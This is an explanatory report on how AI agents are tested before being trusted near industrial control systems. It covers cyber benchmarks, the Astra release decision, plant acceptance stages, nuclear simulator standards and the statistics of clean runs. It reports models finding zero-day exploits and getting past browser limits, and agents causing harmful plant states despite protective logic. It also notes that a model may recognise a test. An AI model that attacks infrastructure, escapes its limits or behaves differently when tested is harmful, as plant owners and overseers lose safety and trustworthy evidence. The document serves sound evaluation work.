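It is reasonable to require realistic targets before a developer declares that a model has passed a threshold for attacking hardened systems, but much less reasonable to require them before the developer rules that ability out. A model with good tools that repeatedly fails on an easy simulated plant will probably fail on a harder real one, whereas failure on a well-defended replica could simply mean that the defences happened to work well in that test. This inference requires the easy plant to give the model everything useful that a real attacker would have, and *PLCBench* showed how much a lack of process information can matter. A success on the easy plant still justifies reversible measures, such as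 delaying a release while the developer runs harder tests.

### Real systems under fixed conditions

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* tries to provide realistic targets while still allowing comparisons between models. Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, sets up real phones, routers, databases and other software with their normal protections. Each challenge fixes the system, the objective, the access and tools the model starts with, and its time or token budget. Nobody plants a flaw or tells the model where to look. The model succeeds only if it recovers a hidden piece of data that the system reveals once the model achieves the objective.

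Developers keep patching real software, so Irregular compares models only on the same snapshot of the challenges and at the same time. A flaw unknown in June might be public by September, which would make the same challenge easier. Irregular also places markers that reveal partial progress. For example, it installs an app with a unique name on a phone. If that name appears in the output of a model that should have access only to the browser, the model has probably got past the browser's limits.

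According to OpenAI, Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included zero-day attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases. It did not break into any fully hardened target or solve any of the seven challenges in the hardest group.

*FrontierCyber* is much better at showing that a model has an ability than at showing that it lacks one. Because the flaws aren't planted, nobody knows in advance whether a challenge can feasibly be solved. Irregular estimates the difficulty beforehand, corrects the estimate after seeing what models do, and judges ability across the whole set. It acknowledges that this gives up the firm limits a planted flaw would provide. Astra's score of zero out of seven could mean that it lacks the skill, or that those seven systems had no flaw that any current attacker could find.

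The benchmark does not yet cover plants either. Irregular is planning to add embedded systems (small computers built into equipment) and challenges in which the model has to avoid setting off alerts. Both would help with OT, but a real PLC in Irregular's laboratory would still be only part of a plant, without the water, the float switch or the operator. A test on a real phone is more complete because it includes nearly everything that matters to an attack on someone's messages.

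### What the Astra decision disclosed about OT

OpenAI's safeguards for Astra cover three kinds of catastrophic scenario, one of which is the disruption of industrial control systems, OT or other critical infrastructure. For each, OpenAI assesses whether the model reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort an attack would need. But the system card's account of Astra's cyber capabilities describes no test on an industrial control system. The evidence came mainly from browsers, operating systems, phones, databases and simulated networks. The test closest to OT involved analysing compiled programs, including some firmware, the software built into devices.

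OpenAI did not need an OT test to designate Astra as Critical, because meeting either of the two conditions for that level is enough. Its summary of the decision matches the condition about zero-day exploits. Its main examples were one browser and one operating system, which is not much support for a claim about "many" hardened systems, even with the zero-days from *FrontierCyber* added. But OpenAI was erring towards stronger safeguards, and a mistake in that direction does less harm.

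The decision to release Astra rested on a different claim, that its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. Since OpenAI counts an attack on industrial systems as severe harm, this claim needs evidence that the safeguards would stop Astra from helping with one. OpenAI keeps some of the details in an internal report because they could help attackers. That is a good reason to withhold methods and results for particular equipment, but a weaker reason not to say whether anyone tested Astra on a simulated or real control system, with what kind of tools and how many times. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers consider linking each threat they identify to particular evaluations, but the public card does not do this for OT.

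Anthropic's policy requires regular reports on the risks of its models. The public versions must note where Anthropic has removed something, and in some cases outsiders must review the full text. These reports could show how Anthropic weighs evidence about operational technology (OT), but the policy does not require an OT test. Google has written specific cyber scenarios for its assessments, but its framework does not state whether any of them involves an industrial plant.

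The missing OT evidence may have made little difference for Astra, because the Critical designation led to stronger safeguards against cyber misuse in general. It matters more for a model that falls short of the general thresholds. Even Kimi K2.7, which did much worse than GPT 5.5 in *PLCBench*, succeeded in some of its runs. A developer that tested such a model only on browsers and office networks could conclude that it needed no extra safeguards without testing what it could do to industrial equipment.

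## What decisions to deploy an agent in a plant need

A plant's owner has to decide whether to let an agent control the equipment, and a good simulator score is only the first piece of evidence for that decision. Industry already introduces new control equipment in stages and lets it control the process only in the last one.

In a factory acceptance test, the buyer watches the finished controls run at the supplier's premises, with simulated signals in place of the plant's. A site acceptance test repeats the important checks after installation, using the plant's own wiring, sensors and network. The new controls may then run in parallel with the old ones, receiving the same readings but unable to send commands. Finally, the owner gives them limited authority, perhaps over one pump during the day shift, and widens it if they work well.

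For an agent at the town's water tank, each stage would add something:

| Stage | What it can show that simulation cannot | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Factory acceptance test | Whether the agent works with the controller and software the plant will use | The site's wiring, sensors and staff |
| Site acceptance test | Whether "pump 2" in the agent's tools is pump 2 on site, and whether the limits block forbidden commands | Weeks of ordinary operation |
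| Parallel operation | How the agent responds to real noise, alarms, wear and maintenance | The effects of its own actions |
| Limited authority | How the plant and its staff respond to what the agent does | Rare events, and actions outside the limits |

Parallel operation doesn't test how an agent handles the results of its own decisions. If the agent would have started the pump at five in the morning but the operator starts it at four, the tank is full for the morning peak, and the agent is then responding to a water level that the operator's decision produced. Its mistakes can't build up, so a month of sensible recommendations doesn't show that it could have run the tank on its own for one night.

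An agent without authority to control the plant can still affect it if operators see the agent's recommendations. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes a similar problem when a plant installs new control-room displays beside the old ones before the new ones work. Operators can get used to the new displays, but they may also use them by mistake. A water company that wanted a fair comparison could hide the agent's recommendations from operators at first and show them later.

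Most agents in industry are still at an early stage. *Agentic AI in OT* (Krans and Idzikowski, 2026) describes agents that watch for anomalies and leave the decision to an operator. Krans and Idzikowski, who both work for a company that builds control systems, expect engineers to test agents' recommendations in digital twins next, starting with narrow processes where errors do little harm. They also report that some engineers and operators are trying out AI tools on their own, often without clear rules from their employers. This practice could bypass all four stages.

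### What a nuclear simulator has to get right

Nuclear control rooms are the best-developed example of relying on simulators, because nobody can practise an accident on a working reactor. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC studied the weaknesses of training simulators and issued guidance in 1981 to correct them. A rule change described in NRC (2001) also lets applicants for an operator's licence gain part of their required experience at the controls on a simulator instead of the reactor.

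ANSI/ANS-3.5 is the standard for these simulators. The current edition, ANSI's *Nuclear Power Plant Simulators for Use in Operator Training and Examination* (2018), was reaffirmed in 2024. It covers how the simulated control room looks and behaves, and calls for tests of steady running, sudden changes, complete training scenarios and the reactor core. Since 2009, the standard has also included testing the simulator after real events at the plant. The American Nuclear Society (2019) explains in the foreword that reactors now run steadily for so long that operators get less experience of other conditions, which makes the simulator more important.

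For malfunctions, NRC staff explained three checks from the 1998 edition:

1. Readings must move in the same direction as they would at the real plant.
2. The simulator must set off every alarm and automatic action that the plant would.
3. It must not set off any that the plant would not.

A simulated tank whose water level rose a metre in 17 minutes would pass the first check even if the real tank, with its worn pump, took 42. Such a loose check may be good enough for teaching someone to follow a procedure, but not for testing an agent that decides when to start the pump. *A Statistical Method for Benchmarking Nuclear Reactor Plant Models* (2024) quotes the same rule from a later edition and proposes an automated, quantitative comparison.

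### Testing the crew and the control room together

An accurate simulator doesn't show that people can run the plant with the equipment they have. NUREG-0711, the NRC's criteria for reviewing control-room designs, therefore includes integrated system validation, which tests equipment, software, procedures and people together. Crews work through scenarios in a copy of the control room that should match the design, including the noise of the air-handling units and the delay in each reading.

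Several of the NRC's criteria would improve tests of AI agents:

- The testers have never worked on the design.
- The crews are representative operators, not engineers or trainers, and nobody picks them for being unusually good. The tests cover minimum, normal and maximum staffing.
- The scenarios include failed instruments, heavy workloads and problems that no procedure fully covers. They don't favour cases in which the designers expect success, or "textbook" accidents.
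- The crews receive the same training as other staff, but no practice on the chosen scenarios.
- The designers resolve any failure on a pass/fail measure before the design is accepted.

Testers also measure the crew's workload and how well it understands the state of the plant. A crew could keep a reactor safe in a test while so overloaded that it could not have handled one more alarm.

A water company could use the same approach to test its agent together with the operators who would supervise it, including one working the night shift alone. The most informative scenario might be an agent that works well for hours and then hands over a problem it can't solve. Tests of an agent alone can't measure whether the operator would take over in time. *NRT-Bench*, the simulated reactor control room, couldn't measure this either, because it used fixed rules in place of the human who would approve important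 actions.

### Doubts about the simulator

The NRC's criteria give several reasons why a crew's performance in a simulator may not carry over to a real event. People may try harder because they know somebody is watching, or behave as they think the testers want, which is the human counterpart of a model recognising a test. Shutting down a simulated reactor also stops no real production, so the crew never has to choose between safety and production. The NRC expects the company seeking approval to allow a margin of error when it interprets the results, because performance may vary slightly more in real events than in tests. The company should also check that the finished control room matches the design the crews tested.

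Nuclear plant simulators are probably least well checked for long emergencies, which are the accidents that matter most. According to the American Nuclear Society, the working group behind the current simulator standard considered the Fukushima accident and left extended scenarios out of scope, though it encouraged people to adapt the standard to them. NRC staff also accept that detailed comparisons may be impractical for the later steps of emergency procedures. Where no plant data or predictions exist, experts have to judge whether the simulator's response looks right.

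Testing a simulator against a past real event helps check its physics, but gives little evidence about how people behave. To learn how well simulator scores predict a crew's behaviour in an accident, researchers would need data on many crews that had been through both simulator tests and real accidents, and serious accidents are too rare for that.

Regulators accept simulator tests of people. The NRC's draft guide *Nuclear Power Plant Simulation Facilities for Use in Operator Training* (2022) states that examiners can pass or fail candidates with confidence because the simulator minimises the major differences from the plant. An agent needs more testing than a human candidate, because examiners know a great deal about how trained people fail and much less about how agents do. Weaknesses also vary from one operator to another but are likely to be the same in every copy of an agent.

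### Advice and binding rules

On 3 December 2025, agencies from seven countries, including CISA, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance recommends an order of testing much like industry's own. It advises operators to start on equipment built for testing, where low fidelity allows quick changes, and then move to more realistic systems outside production, including hardware-in-the-loop. They should test in production only after "sufficient testing" elsewhere.

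The guidance states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". It advises plants to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and to set thresholds for returning to a system without AI. That fallback works only if staff can still run the plant manually, and CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI may erode the skills they need to do so.

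The guidance also favors designs that send data out of the control network without giving the AI system permanent access to it. This suits an agent that advises operators, but an agent that runs a pump itself needs some access, so its owner would have to depart from this advice or find a narrow, controlled route for commands.

How much testing is "sufficient" remains open. In a fictional example about maintaining a generator, CISA sets numerical targets for the benefits, such as 25% less downtime, but requires only that false alarms be "rare". A plant owner would need numerical targets for both the benefits and false alarms.

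None of this guidance is binding, and most of the nuclear documents aren't either:

| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| US federal rule on nuclear simulators | Binding on plants that use simulators to license operators |
| ANSI/ANS-3.5 | Voluntary, but the NRC expects plants to honour a commitment to an edition |
| NRC regulatory guides | Not binding; plants may justify other methods |
| NUREG-0711 | Criteria for NRC reviewers, not a regulation |
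| Joint guidance on AI in OT | Voluntary |

The binding rule, *Simulation facilities* in the eCFR, requires a simulator to show the expected plant response in normal and accident conditions. Plants must test the simulator throughout its life, correct any discrepancies they find and keep test results for up to four years. But the rule covers simulators for human operators and doesn't set a standard for approving an AI agent. CISA says that current international AI standards are mostly designed for IT, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that plants require.

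### How much 300 clean runs can prove

Simple arithmetic shows how much testing a claim of reliability needs. If an agent fails in a share p of runs, and the runs are independent, its chance of completing n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with n clean runs is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

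The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call the result an upper 95% bound. For an agent that fills the tank once a day, it gives:

| Clean runs | Highest compatible failure rate | At that rate, one failure about every |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 10 days |
| 300 | 1% | 100 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3 years |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 27 years |

The agent's true failure rate may be much lower than the upper bound. But an agent that fails on 1% of mornings has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 mornings without a failure, so 300 clean runs can't rule out three or four failures a year.

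Showing at the real tank that the agent fails less than once in ten years would take about thirty years of operation without a failure. The distillation controller at Yokkaichi ran for 35 days without a failure, but if each day is treated as an independent trial, that record is consistent with a failure rate as high as about one every 12 days. Its later years of use are much stronger evidence.

A single failure in 300 runs raises the bound to about 1.6%. If the developer then fixes the fault, the developer can't simply add the earlier clean runs to the new agent's record, because they came from the old agent.

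### When every run shares the same error

A simulator could simulate 3,000 mornings in an afternoon, but they would be independent trials only of the simulated tank. If the simulator always models a new pump and the real pump is worn, every run contains the same error, and more runs won't reveal it.

The expected failure rate at the real tank has two parts:

(chance the simulator is right × failure rate in simulation) + (chance it is wrong × failure rate in that case)

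Suppose, with invented numbers, there is a 10% chance that the simulator leaves out something that would make the agent fail on 20% of real mornings. The second part is then 10% × 20% = 2%. A million clean runs could bring the first part close to zero, but the total would still be about 2%, because none of them could reveal what the simulator leaves out.

A trial on thirty real mornings would be far more useful here. If the simulator were wrong in this way, an agent with limited authority and an operator ready to step in would have a 99.9% chance of failing at least once in that time. Simulation and site trials therefore complement each other. The simulator can expose the agent to thousands of unusual situations, and a fairly short site trial can reveal a large error in the simulator, though a rare error could go undetected in both.

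Repeating the same scenarios causes a similar problem. If a company runs ten scenarios thirty times each, it has 300 runs but has learned about only ten scenarios. Varying pump wear, water demand and sensor accuracy between runs would help, provided the engineers think of the conditions that matter.

### What a safety system can replace

A plant needs less evidence about the agent if a separate safeguard can prevent the worst outcome. Suppose the agent would overfill the tank on at most 1% of mornings, and the float switch fails to cut the pump's power 1% of the time. If the two failures are independent, the tank overflows on at most one morning in 10,000. Showing that the agent alone meets that limit would take 30,000 clean runs, instead of the 300 needed to show the 1% limit.

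The calculation is valid only if the switch is independent of the agent. If the agent could change the switch's setting, or if both relied on the same level sensor, one fault could make both fail at once. The figure for the switch also needs its own evidence, such as results from regular tests.

The main objection is that an agent can do expensive damage without reaching a safety limit. It could start and stop the pump every few minutes until the motor wears out, or leave the tank just above its low-level alarm on the night of a large fire. The float switch would not prevent either. Agents in *PLCBench* also caused harmful states despite the controllers' protective logic. Even a safety system that works can be expensive, because it may shut the plant down.

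The float switch therefore reduces the evidence needed to show that the agent won't flood the street, but not the evidence needed to show that it won't ruin the pump. The owner could add limits, such as a maximum number of pump starts per hour, but these would also leave the agent less room to be useful. The owner still needs evidence about the agent itself for any harm that remains possible within the limits, though less of it if the harm is cheap to repair.

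### After an update

A plant owner approves a particular model with a particular scaffold. If the supplier replaces the model or an engineer rewrites the agent's instructions, the earlier clean runs no longer bound the failure rate of the new version. If ten monthly versions have 30 clean runs each, the bound for each version is 10%, because the runs can't be pooled as if one version had 300.

Nuclear practice offers a way to decide how much testing to repeat after a change. The NRC expects plants to reconsider integrated system validation when a modification may change operators' tasks or how demanding they are, but accepts that a minor change may not need it. NRC staff also explain that a training simulator may need revalidation after a change of computer platform or operating system, even if nobody has deliberately changed the simulated plant.

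Owners can't easily tell in advance which changes to an agent are minor. New tools greatly raised some models' scores on the live *CritBench* tasks, and a safety adviser that protected one model in *NRT-Bench* gave another no clear benefit. A cautious owner would treat a new model as a new agent, test it on the old scenarios and some new ones, and return it to parallel operation before restoring the agent's authority. For a small change to the instructions, running the old and new versions on the same scenarios might be enough if a mistake would be cheap to repair.

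The owner can do this only if it controls when updates happen. CISA advises plants to require details of AI features in their supplier contracts and to keep control over when those features are on. For an agent that runs on a supplier's servers, the contract would also need to fix the model version and require the supplier to give enough notice before withdrawing it.

Changes to the plant can undermine an approval too. CISA warns that altering a production process can make an AI model less accurate. NRC staff give the example of a nuclear plant that changes its equipment shortly before a licensing exam but doesn't update the simulator. The candidates might then demonstrate different skills from those the real plant needs, which could call their licences into question.

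Engineers may also discover that the simulator was wrong all along. If the error has mistrained a nuclear plant's operators, the plant has to work out how far the problem extends and retrain them where necessary. A water company that found such an error would have to review every version of the agent it had approved with that simulator, including the one running the pump.
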